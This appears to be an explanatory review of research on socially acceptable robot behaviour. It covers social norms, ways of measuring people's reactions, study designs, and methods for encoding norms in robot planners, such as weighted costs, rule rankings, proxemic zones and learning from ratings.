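# Social norms, interaction history and affective feedback as constraints on robot behaviour

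## What makes a robot's behaviour socially acceptable, and how is that measured?

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots behave around one another. One of its topics is social acceptability, the degree to which the people affected by a robot's behaviour judge it appropriate to the situation. A robot can do its job without hurting anyone and still behave in a way those people find unacceptable.

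*Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) analysed six hours of video of two cleaning robots in a large European airport. In one clip, a robot fails to behave in a socially acceptable way around three people queuing for service in front of a café. It turns and heads for the gap between the first and second person. The man at the front steps forward and the two women behind him step back, but the robot stops, wiggling slightly from side to side, while all three stare at it. The second person makes still more room, but the robot does not use it. Its steering wheel spins right, then left, and it goes round the queue instead, so the third person has to get out of its way.

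The robot hit nobody, cleaning staff told the researchers that the robots saved time, and the people who ran them considered them a success. But most people would think a human cleaner rude for pushing a mop through a queue like that. Brown and colleagues argue that such disruptions matter because small frustrations add up, and will add up faster as robots become common, and because the cleaners were already doing a good deal of unnoticed work to keep the robots out of trouble. They take seriously the objection that the delays were short and that public places absorb small disruptions all day. The researchers picked their clips for what designers could learn from them, so the video is good evidence that such trouble happens but can't show how often.

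### Social norms

The robot at the café broke a social norm, an unwritten, shared rule about which actions are required, permitted or forbidden in a situation. Here, the norm is that people in a queue take their turn in order and others do not push through. Lawrence (2023), in *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, a master's thesis on robots that break norms, adds that violations tend to draw ridicule, exclusion or other social pressure, which helps sustain the norm. Most of the norms that matter for robots concern everyday behaviour. *NormAct* (2026), a simulated test of robot planners, includes waiting in a queue, not interrupting, turning off taps, returning shared objects and staying out of private rooms.

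A descriptive norm is what people in a group usually do. Lawrence's example is a library, where people generally keep quiet and stay off their phones. An injunctive norm is what people in a group approve or disapprove of. For example, they disapprove of theft and vandalism. The two kinds of norm often coincide, as in the library, where most people also disapprove of noise. But they can differ. People often interrupt each other even though they dislike being interrupted, so a robot that learned only by watching what people do would learn to interrupt.

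In Lawrence's own experiment, a robot broke both kinds of norm while playing a competitive scavenger hunt against each participant. It broke injunctive norms by taking the participant's object instead of its own and by damaging boxes marked "fragile", and descriptive norms by making a disruptive noise in a shared laboratory and by using up part of the participant's turn. The classification is debatable, since people surely also disapprove of someone who takes their turn, but the examples give a sense of the range of violations.

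Authors use these terms differently. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account appears in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), does not count descriptive norms as social norms. In her account, people follow a descriptive norm, such as a fashion, because they expect others to follow it. They follow a social norm, such as queuing, because they also believe that others think they ought to. Lawrence's wider usage, which covers both, is more convenient for robotics because a robot can annoy people by breaking either kind of norm.

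Politeness between people is probably too simple a standard for acceptable robot behaviour. *Social appropriateness in HMI*, which proposes a five-factor model of appropriateness for people and machines, leaves open whether findings about humans carry over. Lawrence's review of earlier work includes a study in which people found a robot less intrusive when it took a fixed position outside the queue for a lift, which is not what a polite person would do. Holthaus (2021), in *How does a robot's social credibility relate to its perceived trustworthiness?*, distinguishes acceptable behaviour from "socially credible" behaviour, which is behaviour within the range expected from a human partner. Behaviour may have one quality without the other, as when a robot interrupts a conversation (credible but not acceptable) or pretends to empathise (acceptable but not credible).

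### Acceptability, acceptance and safety

Acceptability, as defined above, is a judgement about an action in a situation. Acceptance is about the product, and whether people are willing to have it in their home, workplace or street at all. Physical safety is about whether the robot injures people or damages things. In public arguments about delivery robots, people conflate all three.

*We had to get out of the way*, published by MyJoyOnline, quotes John Roberts, a Chicago resident who thought the first delivery robot he saw was "kind of neat". He then met one while out walking with his family, and they had to dodge it on the strip of pavement meant for pedestrians. His complaint about what one robot did grew into a petition, with about 4,400 signatures, to suspend the robots across the city, which raised the broader question of whether people accept them there. Starship Technologies, which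 makes delivery robots used in Britain, responds to hostility there by saying that its machines are perfectly safe. Even if they are, that does not address the objection to having to step aside.

In a more extreme case, Geo News' *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026) reports that a DoorDash delivery robot drove into an active police operation and did not turn back when officers warned it off. The company had to send a technician to remove it. A company spokesperson said that the robot "stopped and waited safely", and it may have, but the police wanted it to leave.

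Safety does affect acceptance. CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* reports that after a delivery robot smashed through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter, hurting nobody, one city councillor said the future of the pilot scheme would depend on the robots' safety. Another said the scheme would not expand because a survey had found most residents against it. Residents can oppose a robot for its crashes, its manners, its cameras or its effect on jobs, so their opposition is weak evidence of which of its actions they found inappropriate.

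Some researchers define safety more broadly. *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of how well AI models understand norms in physical settings, counts psychological harms such as stress as a safety matter. By that standard, a robot should not use a dangerous cutting tool near people at all, even if it pauses the tool when someone touches it. The narrower sense, bodily harm and damage, is more useful here because it lets us say that the robot in the café queue was safe and still in the wrong. It also fits *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, a survey by Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025) that treats safety as a hard constraint on the robot and the norms of a place as a soft one.

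### Norms, history and affect

To behave acceptably, a robot needs information about more than the positions of obstacles. Thompson and colleagues define the social context of an interaction as all the attributes that influence it, whether of the people and robots involved, their surroundings or the relations between them. Of these many attributes, three kinds matter most for acceptability: the norms of the place, people's past experience with the robot, and what they are feeling now.

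A robot can use social norms before anyone has met it, so they are the natural starting point in an airport, where nearly every encounter is between strangers. Their weakness is that they are general. A norm against walking through queues is also useless to a robot that cannot tell a queue from three people who happen to be standing near a counter.

Interaction history is the record of a robot's earlier encounters with a person or group. It supplies details that general rules of politeness can't. For example, a care-home robot might have on record that one resident likes a chat in the morning and another has twice asked it to leave. A robot has no such record for a stranger, but experience of the place could still help. One of the airport robots cleaned without trouble around a closed gate, then got stuck in the crowd when a plane disembarked, until a supervisor drove it away. A record of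 earlier crowds at that gate might have kept it clear.

Affective signals are facial expressions, tones of voice, gestures or bodily changes that a robot or researcher takes as evidence of how someone feels. Because they concern a particular person at a particular moment, they can show that a usually sound rule is wrong in that situation, or that a person who used to enjoy the robot has had enough. Reactions can also reveal a norm that nobody has stated. *NormGym* (2026) tests this with software agents and 50 deliberately arbitrary norms that the agents cannot know in advance. An agent can break a norm but is then publicly sanctioned, and it must infer the rule from these episodes and apply it in new situations.

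People react only after a robot has broken a norm, and their reactions are hard to interpret. The people in the café queue were amused when the robot turned towards one of them, so a robot that treated smiles as approval would learn to drive into queues.

### What the measures can show

Researchers most often measure what people think of a robot's behaviour by giving them a questionnaire afterwards. In the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), people rate how closely they associate attributes with the robot. The attributes are grouped into warmth (e.g. "happy"), competence (e.g. "reliable") and discomfort (e.g. "scary"). The older Godspeed questionnaire has five scales: anthropomorphism (how humanlike the robot seems), animacy (how alive it seems), likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. The perceived safety scale measures how safe people feel, which may have little to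 do with how safe they are.

The separate scales are useful because a robot can gain on one and lose on another, for instance by seeming more competent but also more frightening. But as Holthaus points out, both questionnaires measure acceptability only indirectly. Participants rate the robot in general, and researchers then infer from differences between conditions whether a behaviour was acceptable. A low warmth score does not identify the action that caused it. Appropriateness ratings measure acceptability directly, by having people score how fitting a particular action would be in a given scene. Lawrence's experiment did something similar afterwards, recording which of the four violations participants had noticed and how severe they thought each one was. This is a sensible check, since a violation that nobody noticed cannot have lowered the scores.

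Trust scales measure how far people say they would rely on the robot. Holthaus notes that researchers in the field use several definitions of trust, most of which combine a judgement of reliability with something more emotional, so two studies of "trust" may not have measured the same thing. Stated trust also doesn't always predict what people will do. Lawrence's review describes an experiment in which a robot asked people to do odd things, such as throw letters in the bin or water a house plant with orange juice. People were just as likely to comply whether or not they thought the robot was reliable and trustworthy.

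NASA-TLX, a questionnaire from aviation and space research, measures workload: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. It can show whether a robot makes a task harder for the people around it. *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary crash cart, a hospital trolley for emergency supplies, with a robotic one that helped staff find things during resuscitation exercises. Mental demand and effort were lower when the robot gave spoken guidance than when it gave visual cues or when staff used the ordinary cart. Yet frustration was slightly higher with the robot than with the ordinary cart, which a single workload total could have hidden. The scales don't identify the cause of the frustration, and a robot could reduce everyone's workload and still be rude.

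Observing behaviour avoids relying on people's reports of their feelings, which they may not know or admit. Researchers count or describe actions such as stepping aside, staring, complying, speaking to the robot or snatching bags out of its path. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), for which researchers walked alongside delivery robots on city streets, found that people consistently gave way to the robots and that the robots rarely moved first to avoid people. This shows who adjusted, but not whether the pedestrians were being kind, cautious or resigned.

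Physiological readings can reveal changes that people may not report. Lawrence used two sensors on the participant's hand. One measured skin conductance, which rises briefly with sweating, and the analysis counted the peaks. The other tracked the pulse to obtain heart-rate variability, which the thesis calculates as the root mean square of the differences between successive heartbeat intervals. Lower variability often accompanies stress. Researchers can match the readings to particular events, such as the robot taking the participant's object, but they cannot tell from the sensors alone whether a change reflects anger, surprise or the excitement of a close game. Other evidence can help distinguish these, as can a control group that plays the same game against a well-behaved robot. *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour* (Lawrence, Azizi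 and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the experiment, therefore reports questionnaires, observed behaviour and physiology together.

### How the studies differ

The value of a measure also depends on what participants encountered, and much of the literature involves no participants. Lawrence and a colleague read 204 papers in full for the review in the thesis, a later version of which appeared as *The Role of Social Norms in Human–Robot Interaction* (2025). They excluded 118 for having no user study. The final set of 69 included work with physical robots, simulated robots, videos and still pictures.

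| Type of study | What the participant meets | Who decides the robot's moves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video or picture | A recording or image, followed by questions | The researchers, in advance | How people act with the robot in front of them |
| Simulation | A virtual robot, often alongside a character the participant controls | Software or a script | Whether the result holds in a real, crowded room |
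| Wizard of Oz | A physical robot | A hidden person | Whether a robot could make the same choices itself |
| Live autonomous | A physical robot | The robot's own software | Which part of the behaviour caused the reaction, unless there is a comparison group |

Video is cheap and shows everyone the same behaviour, but viewers are not affected by what the robot does, so they may not mind if it cuts into somebody else's queue. Simulations differ in whether people take part. In some, people steer characters around the virtual robot. *NormAct* has no human participants, and its software scores separately whether a planner reached its goal and whether it kept to the norm.

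A Wizard of Oz study lets researchers test a behaviour before anyone can build it. *Help or Hindrance* (2025) describes a pilot in a mock hospital room, where an operator controlled the robot's help. Participants worked with blinking lights, with lights and speech, and with no feedback, then rated their workload using NASA-TLX. This design can indicate which kind of help people find least taxing, but it doesn't test whether the robot could have known when to speak, which is usually the harder problem.

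Live studies of autonomous robots include the robots' real mistakes, such as those in the airport video. These studies are less controlled, and the robots are sometimes less autonomous than they appear. In the street study, the researchers saw an operator monitoring a delivery robot from a distance. When the customer arrived, the operator ducked into a shop to avoid being seen.

### Legibility and predictability

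Two further terms describe how well people can read a robot's motion. Predictability is how well the motion matches what observers expect when they know its goal. Legibility is how quickly and confidently observers can infer the robot's intent from its motion. Neither guarantees acceptability, since a robot that drove steadily and obviously through the middle of a queue would be easy to read but still rude. Poor legibility also causes problems. In another of the airport clips, a robot stops directly in the path of a mother and child. They wait a few seconds, unable to tell whether it has stopped to let them pass or is stuck. When they start to walk around it, the robot sets off again into their new path, and the mother has to pull the child along almost at a run.

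## How is a social norm written into a robot's planner?

A planner is the software that compares a robot's possible routes or actions and picks one. It works with numbers and logical conditions, so a designer who wants a robot to stop cutting through queues has to express the norm in those terms. The designer can forbid every plan that breaks the norm (a hard constraint), penalize plans that break it (a soft constraint), write a logical rule that applies only under certain conditions, or attach the norm to a role, such as customer or cleaner, within a shared activity. Many systems combine several of these. They differ most in what the robot does when it cannot satisfy every norm at once.

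### Hard limits and prices

With a hard constraint, the planner considers only plans that satisfy a condition C and picks the one with the lowest task objective. With a soft constraint, it considers all plans and minimizes task objective + w × violation, where violation measures how badly the plan breaks the norm and w is a weight that the designer picks.

Suppose a robot has to get past two people talking in a corridor. The direct route is 10 m long and passes 0.4 m from them. A detour is 14 m long and keeps 1.2 m away. The designer uses this cost, with everything in metres:

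cost = length + w × max(0, 1.2 − distance)

Because of the "max", the penalty applies only when the robot comes closer than 1.2 m. The total is 10 + 0.8w for the direct route and 14 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour only if w exceeds 5. At w = 5, the robot will travel up to five extra metres to avoid one metre of intrusion.

If the designer makes 1.2 m a hard limit instead, the robot always takes the detour and there is no weight to tune. But if a trolley blocks the detour, the robot has no permitted plan and is stuck. With the weighted cost, it would take the direct route whatever the weight, because that is the only route left.

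*CORNAV* (2026), a navigation system for robots on building sites, uses both hard and soft constraints. Its planner divides the floor into cells, each with a base cost that rises near obstacles. The robot may not enter a hard zone, and the system reports a job as impossible if its destination is inside one. Cells in a soft zone have five times their base cost, so the robot will usually go up to four metres out of its way to avoid each metre of the zone. The zones change with the building schedule, so the same request can produce different routes at different times.

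The trolley case is a good reason to make safety a hard constraint and social norms soft ones, as Thompson and colleagues do. A robot should stop if it would otherwise hit someone, but if it stops permanently because it can't keep 1.2 m away, it blocks a corridor, which also breaks a social norm.

Real planners add up more terms than the one in the corridor example. The planner in *Bi3* (2026), a dataset of people and robots moving around each other, uses a weighted sum of three: the squared distance to the goal, the intrusion on people's personal space, and a penalty for leaving the workspace. It predicts how nearby people will move over a short period, finds the robot movements with the lowest sum, and repeats the process as the robot moves. This technique is called model predictive control.

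Those weights are hard to choose well. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on self-driving cars, points out that the right weights vary a lot between scenarios and that people easily misinterpret them. It also mentions that a weighted sum can make some reasonable compromises unreachable. Suppose the corridor has a third route, 12.5 m long and passing 0.7 m from the pair. Its weighted sum is 12.5 + 0.5w, which is lower than the detour's only if w is below 3 and lower than the direct route's only if w is above about 8.3. No weight will select it, though plenty of people would think it the best of the three.

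### Ranking the norms

A designer can rank the norms instead of giving each one a numerical penalty. The planner first compares plans by how badly they break the most important norm. If some plans tie for best, it compares those on the next norm, and so on down the list. This is called lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

For the corridor, the ranking might put not hitting anyone first, keeping 1.2 m away from people second, and keeping the route short third. Neither route hits anyone. The direct route intrudes by 0.8 m and the detour doesn't intrude at all, so the robot takes the detour without comparing lengths. If a trolley blocks the detour, the robot takes the direct route because it has the smallest violation of any remaining plan. If the robot could squeeze along the far wall, 0.6 m away, it would do that instead.

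*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) presents an early version of minimum-violation planning, which looks for a plan that satisfies as many of the high-priority rules as possible, even if it has to break minor ones for a while. Halder and colleagues give the example of a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle. The car can't get past if it may never cross the lane boundary, but if avoiding collisions and making progress both matter more than staying in lane, it pulls out, passes the vehicle and returns to its lane.

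Ordinary optimisation software minimises a single number, and in general no formula can turn a ranking of continuous quantities into one number. Halder and colleagues therefore round each violation to one of a limited number of levels, then pack the levels into one long binary number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. In a decimal version, if the corridor robot counts intrusion in steps of 0.1 m and writes the count in front of a three-digit length in metres, the direct route scores 8010 and the detour scores 0014. The robot takes the detour because its score is lower, and no route under 1,000 m can be long enough to outweigh one step of intrusion.

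This is also the problem with ranking, because a robot that followed the ranking strictly would take a 900 m detour to pass someone at 1.2 m instead of 1.1 m. Coarser rounding helps a little, since very small intrusions then count as none. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) compromises by giving every rule both a priority and a weight. The planner trades off rules of equal priority by weight, but it never breaks a higher-priority rule to satisfy lower-priority ones.

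A planner can also leave some norms unranked. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe one such method, which they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A "rulebook" is a set of rules drawn from law, ethics and local culture, each with a measure of how badly a plan violates it. One rule may outrank another, or the two may be equal or incomparable (*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, 2021). This is closer to how people think about manners, since few of us could say whether interrupting is worse than blocking a doorway. However, the planner can end up with several "best" plans and no way to choose between them.

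### Personal space

Keeping a proper distance is by far the most commonly modelled norm. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2023) finds it in the vast majority of planners designed to behave well around people. One likely reason is that a robot that avoids obstacles already measures distances.

The numbers come from the anthropologist Edward Hall, who coined the term proxemics for the study of how people use and defend the space around them, and who divided that space into four zones. *Socially reactive navigation models for mobile robots in dynamic environments* (2023) lists the intimate zone as extending to 0.45 m, the personal zone to 1.2 m and the social zone to 3.6 m, with public space beyond. In the corridor example, the direct route enters the intimate zone, while the detour stays at the edge of the personal zone.

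The simplest planners draw a circle around each person and keep the robot out of it. More often, planners penalize the robot for being near a person, and the penalty falls with distance along a bell curve. Later models replaced the circle with an egg shape because, as *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) explains, pedestrians care more about the space in front of them than in other directions. *Socially-aware Object Transportation by a Mobile Manipulator in Static Planar Environments* (2025) uses a curve with separate widths for the front, sides and rear. It applies the penalty to the robot's base, its arm and the object it is carrying, which matters when the object is long.

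Designers can also use the cost in training. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026), a robot learns by trial and error, and its reward at each step depends partly on how far it intrudes into Hall's zones. The costs from everyone nearby add up to a total C, which the formula 1 − e^(−C) maps to a value between 0 and 1, so the penalty stays bounded however dense the crowd is.

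A robot can annoy people in ways that its distance from them doesn't capture. *Navigating the Crowd* (2026) adds a penalty for heading towards the nearest person and another for "social work". Social work is based on the social force model, which treats pedestrians as if they pushed each other away, more strongly the closer they are. It is the sum of these forces along a route, and it measures the total disturbance. A robot that hovers beside someone for ten seconds therefore scores worse than one that passes quickly at the same distance.

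Groups need separate treatment because people in conversation also claim the space between them. Adam Kendon, who studied how people arrange themselves when they talk, called the arrangement an F-formation. Its members stand around an inner area, the o-space, which strangers may not enter. A planner that only draws circles around individuals can miss this space. If the two people in the corridor stood 3 m apart, a robot could drive exactly between them, stay 1.5 m from each and satisfy the 1.2 m limit, but still interrupt their conversation. Some planners therefore also penalize paths through the group's shared space. The café queue would need another model, since people in a queue mostly face the same way.

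Hall's distances come from studying people and may not suit robots. *Mind Your Manners!* (2020) cites evidence that people at first want a robot to stay in the social zone and let it into the personal zone only after some contact with it. The robot's appearance also matters. In *Sharing Spaces with Robots in a Home Scenario*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues had robots approach 33 people in a furnished flat, and each person pressed a button when the robot was close enough. Participants let mechanical-looking robots come much closer than robots with a head and arms. However, their ratings of how humanlike the robot was did not significantly predict the distance they chose, so the difference may not mean that people expect better manners from a humanlike robot.

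Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) report the fullest test of these costs in *RESONATE*. They ran a small wheeled robot past real people 320 times, using eight planners in eight situations, such as overtaking someone in a corridor. Thirty participants rated its behaviour. Two standard planners each came in three versions: one that treated people as ordinary obstacles, one with a bell-curve cost around people, and one with a social work cost. The social costs usually reduced the time the robot spent in people's intimate zone.

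Keeping further away didn't reliably please people. When the robot had to turn into a narrow passage as someone came out, one planner with a social work cost kept the greatest average distance from the nearest person, 0.83 m, partly because it stopped at the corner just as the pedestrian appeared. It failed in four runs out of five, and participants gave it the lowest overall rating of the eight planners, 2.38 out of 5. The highest rating, 3.85, went to a planner with no social cost, which averaged 0.50 m. The social work cost alone doesn't explain the low rating, because the other standard planner used the same cost, succeeded in all five runs and scored 3.80. With only five runs per combination, Trepella and colleagues treat most of their comparisons as tendencies. The pattern is still plausible, because distance is only a proxy for comfort and a robot that puts it above everything else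 can end up in people's way.

### Rules with conditions

A distance cost applies all the time, but many norms don't. People greet someone when they meet, not every minute after that. A logical rule can capture this with an activation condition:

if [condition], then [action] is required (or forbidden), until [end condition]

Ribino and Lodato, at the Italian research council's institute ICAR, describe a robot on its way to collect a packet from a post office. Its rules make it "desirable" to apologise after bumping into someone and to give up a seat to an elderly person. When the robot bumps into somebody, the first rule is activated and the robot adds an apology to its plan. Later, it gives up its seat when an elderly customer arrives. The post office scenario illustrates the method and was not a trial with the public.

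Rules about order and timing need more than ordinary logic, so many researchers write them in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) use it to write four norms for a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot, each with a weight: keeping the rooms clean (1), not talking to people while they are speaking (5), avoiding damage to itself (200), and not letting people get injured (40,000).

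Kasenberg and Scheutz define two norms as conflicting when the robot ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. In standard logics of obligation, a single conflict makes everything obligatory. Their planner instead lets the robot suspend any norm at any time step, for a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Penalties are discounted by 1% for each step into the future, and the planner looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total.

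In one scenario, there is broken glass on the floor and a person is on the phone in the next room. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot, which carries a penalty of 200. Ignoring it would risk an injury, which carries a far higher penalty. Warning the person carries a penalty of 3.96 for probably interrupting the call, plus 100 for leaving the floor dirty permanently, or 103.96 in total. The robot therefore warns the person and leaves the glass on the floor.

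The interruption seems right, but leaving glass on the floor indefinitely is odd, and it depends on how steeply the planner discounts future costs. If they shrank by 0.5% per step instead of 1%, the same arithmetic would put the cost of warning at about 204, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. They tested the method in four small simulated scenarios with two rooms and one randomly moving "human", and the robot was given all the probabilities in advance. The test shows that the method can produce sensible trade-offs, but that the results depend heavily on numbers few users would think to check.

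Another advantage of explicit rules is that the robot can say which one it broke. A planner that has only a total cost can't readily do this. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, a shopping robot must leave the shop with everything but must not take anything it hasn't bought. It buys a pair of glasses and leaves a watch behind. When a person asks which rules it broke, it replies that it did not leave the store holding the watch.

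### Roles and institutions

Some norms depend on who someone is in a situation. A customer at the café has to wait in line and the barista doesn't. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, call the whole arrangement an institution. They define it as a set of roles, a set of actions, a set of relevant objects ("artifacts") and a set of norms that connect them. A norm has the general form:

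qualifier (role, action, object or other role)

A social norm can be written as a statement such as must (buyer, pay, seller), which means that the buyer must pay the seller. Qualifiers such as "before" can link two statements, for example to require the buyer to pay before receiving the goods. Other norms limit how many people can fill a role.

An institution in this sense is written without reference to any particular robot, and a separate step, called grounding, connects it to the real world. For a sale, a Nao robot might be the buyer, its "give" movement the act of paying, and banknotes the payment. The software checks that whoever fills a role can physically do what the role requires. It can then check a sequence of events against each norm. In Tomic and colleagues' example, a sale takes place when the robot gives cash to a woman called Sally and she gives it a battery. If she hands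 back the cash instead, the movements are the same but no sale has taken place.

The researchers tested the idea with a children's game in which a runner visits letters marked on the floor and says a word beginning with each, while a catcher follows. Two robots played first. The researchers then replaced the robot runner with a child by changing one entry in the grounding, without changing the norms. This shows that designers can reuse norms, though it doesn't show whether anyone found the robots' behaviour acceptable.

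Roles would help with the airport cleaning robot from the previous section. It is not a customer, so "wait your turn" doesn't apply to it, but "don't break up the queue" applies to anyone passing by. One weakness of the framework is that it treats norms as hard constraints, so the robot can get stuck if no plan satisfies all of them. Another is that it doesn't combine the norms of different institutions, although people often belong to several at once. Children playing a game at school, for example, are still subject to the school's rules. Tomic and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

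### Fuzzy rules that adapt: SONAR

Written rules are full of vague words. "Keep your voice low in meetings" doesn't specify a number of decibels, and people in different places would choose different levels. SONAR (from "social norm aware robots"), a control system for social robots, handles this vagueness with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, a distance of 2 m might count as "low" to degree 0.8 and "medium" to degree 0.2.

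SONAR first collects data from the robot's cameras and microphones, then uses fuzzy rules to characterize the social situation, for example as mainly sociable or mainly about duty. Ordinary if-then rules then determine what the robot must or must not do. One requires the robot to greet a person who is visible at a social distance if the situation is sociable and the robot hasn't greeted them yet. Another set of rules, many of them fuzzy, determines how the robot acts, such as how loudly it speaks.

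SONAR can adjust the meaning of the vague words in its rules while the robot is running. For a rule such as keeping a "medium" distance in sociable situations, the robot records the distances that people keep in those situations. After a set number of observations (10 or 40 in the tests), it moves the centre of "medium" to their average and bases the width of the band on their standard deviation. In a country where people stand closer together, "medium" would become a shorter distance. The rules, obligations and prohibitions stay the same. Because the method copies what people do, it can learn descriptive norms but not injunctive ones.

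The developers tested the two halves of the system separately. In December 2022, 25 adults at Delft University of Technology talked to a Nao robot running SONAR with adaptation switched off, and to the same robot running as a plain chatbot with the same language model. Across five tasks, such as greeting the robot or telling it a secret, the SONAR version averaged a 77% success rate. Participants rated its behaviour as more appropriate than the chatbot's. But the SONAR version also started conversations and moved more expressively, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norms.

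The developers tested adaptation on two simulated societies, giving the robot 1,000 observations at a time. Its estimates settled close to the true values soon after it reached the minimum number of observations, even when it misread one situation in five. This suggests that the arithmetic works, but the developers generated the observations from the same rules that they had given the robot, and real people are unlikely to behave so consistently.

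### A policy with adjustable manners: SoGuDiff

Many navigation robots learn a single way of behaving and must be retrained to change it. *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, September 2026) describes a robot whose social behaviour an operator can adjust while it is in use. The operator can change four settings, each from −1 to +1: how much distance the robot keeps, which side it passes on, how readily it gives way, and how strongly it avoids splitting groups.

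Norm costs enter during training. A planner generates many candidate routes through a simulated scene and keeps several with the lowest total cost. The cost includes penalties for entering personal space, cutting in front of people and driving through groups, along with a term for making progress. The settings change the scale of these penalties. The distance setting, for example, increases the protected radius from about 0.5 m at −1 to about 3.7 m at +1, following Hall's zones. Each demonstration varies only one setting.

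A diffusion model then learns to imitate the demonstrations. It starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a usable path remains. To steer the model, the software compares its predictions with and without a given setting and amplifies the difference. Adding the differences for several settings lets the robot combine manners that never appeared together in training.

A final stage adjusts the path to the robot's physical limits and to a required clearance from obstacles. The clearance is a soft constraint during the search, so that a bad starting path doesn't make the search fail. A hard limit applies afterwards, and the robot brakes if the resulting path still falls too far short of the clearance. This doesn't guarantee safety, as the authors acknowledge, partly because the software assumes that pedestrians keep the same speed and direction.

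In 500 simulated crowd scenes, SoGuDiff with neutral settings reached its goal 99% of the time, more often than any of the ten planners it was compared with. It was also the fastest, though some of the others spent less time in people's personal space. In another 500 scenes, with situations such as corridors and groups, changing the distance setting from −1 to +1 raised the average clearance from 2.27 m to 3.28 m. Raising the group setting cut the time spent between people walking together from 20% to 7.5%.

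Imitation weakened the group norm, however. The original norm-cost planner, run directly with the group setting at maximum, spent only 1% of the time splitting groups. But it ran out of time in 26% of the scenes, while the trained model always reached the goal. Whether the trained model is the better choice depends on how much people mind having their group split, which the simulation couldn't measure because its pedestrians did not react to the robot.

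Settings can also conflict. With the group setting at maximum and the distance setting at minimum, the robot split groups 17.2% of the time, compared with 18% at neutral, so the low distance setting almost cancelled the effect of the high group setting. Schaible and colleagues also drove a real robot with different settings and showed that its style visibly changed, but they did not ask people to rate it. Their results show that the robot behaves according to the norm costs, but the ratings in *RESONATE* are a reason not to assume that people will like the result.

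### Exceptions

Most planners resolve conflicts between norms as they arise, using weights or rankings, because designers can't list every exception in advance. A rule against interrupting a phone call, for example, would need exceptions for broken glass, a fire, a caller who has asked for a reminder, and so on. Halder and colleagues consider listing all the exceptions often intractable even for driving, where traffic law already specifies much of the behaviour.

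Weights replace a long list of exceptions with a few numbers, but those numbers imply exceptions too. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's example, injury has a weight of 40,000 and interruption a weight of 5, so the robot should interrupt a call if doing so reduces the chance of injury by more than roughly 1 in 8,000. A strict ranking is more extreme, because any reduction in risk, however small, would justify any number of interruptions. Neither looks much like human judgement, and a designer might not notice the problem until the robot had repeatedly interrupted calls.

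Computation also limits how many norms a planner can handle. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner considers keeping or suspending each norm at every step, so the number of combinations doubles with each norm added. Four norms give 16 combinations and 20 give more than a million. They suggest having the robot consider only the norms likely to be relevant, as people presumably do, but that requires it to recognise what kind of situation it is in.

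SONAR's trial shows how easily a hand-written rule can go wrong. In one task, the robot was supposed to become more deferential when the participant put on a captain's hat. Its rule was to act as a subordinate whenever it saw a captain's hat, so in some sessions it started deferring while the hat was still on the table. The developers proposed a more precise rule, that someone must be wearing the hat. That would fix this case, but they also concluded that nobody could write rules for every situation by hand. *Mind Your Manners!* instead has the robot learn from people's ratings of what would be appropriate in particular scenes.

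## Can a robot learn what is appropriate from people's ratings?

Researchers can show people a scene, ask how appropriate each possible robot action would be, and train a model to predict the ratings. The robot then applies the model to scenes nobody has rated, so researchers don't have to write a rule for every situation. Raters report what they approve of, so their ratings reflect injunctive norms, which SONAR cannot learn.

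### MannersDB

Most of the work in this section builds on MannersDB, the dataset that *Mind Your Manners!* introduced. It has 1,000 pictures of a simulated living room containing Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot about the height of a child. A program placed adults, children and pets around the room at random. Each picture comes with 29 numbers describing it, such as how many people there are, how far away the nearest child is and whether music is playing.

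Raters judged eight actions in each picture, including vacuuming, carrying drinks and carrying furniture. In some pictures the robot would act within a circle around itself, and in others it would move along an arrow. The researchers count the circle and arrow versions of each action separately, which gives 16 actions. Fifteen people rated each picture from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate") and explained their scores in a sentence or two. They also said whether the picture showed a child or an animal, which caught people who weren't looking.

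Distance mattered most for intrusive actions. Vacuuming, mopping and carrying furniture scored higher the further the robot was from the nearest person, while carrying drinks depended much less on distance. Starting a conversation scored best when the robot was close to someone and the two faced each other, whereas the other actions scored best when neither faced the other. A planner that applied the same distance penalty to every action would therefore penalize the robot for coming close enough to talk.

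The researchers were surprised that starting a conversation scored highest in the intimate zone, because earlier studies suggest that people prefer a robot to be a little further away. Perhaps people find it easier to approve of a robot half a metre from somebody else than one that close to themselves.

Raters often differed. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between scenes rather than between raters. For a single rater, it was 0.32 for vacuuming within a circle and only 0.05 for carrying drinks. Averaging all the raters raised these figures to 0.85 and 0.38, because individual differences partly cancel out. The figure for drinks could be low even if raters mostly agreed. If nearly everyone finds an action acceptable in every scene, scores barely differ between scenes, so most of the variation is between raters.

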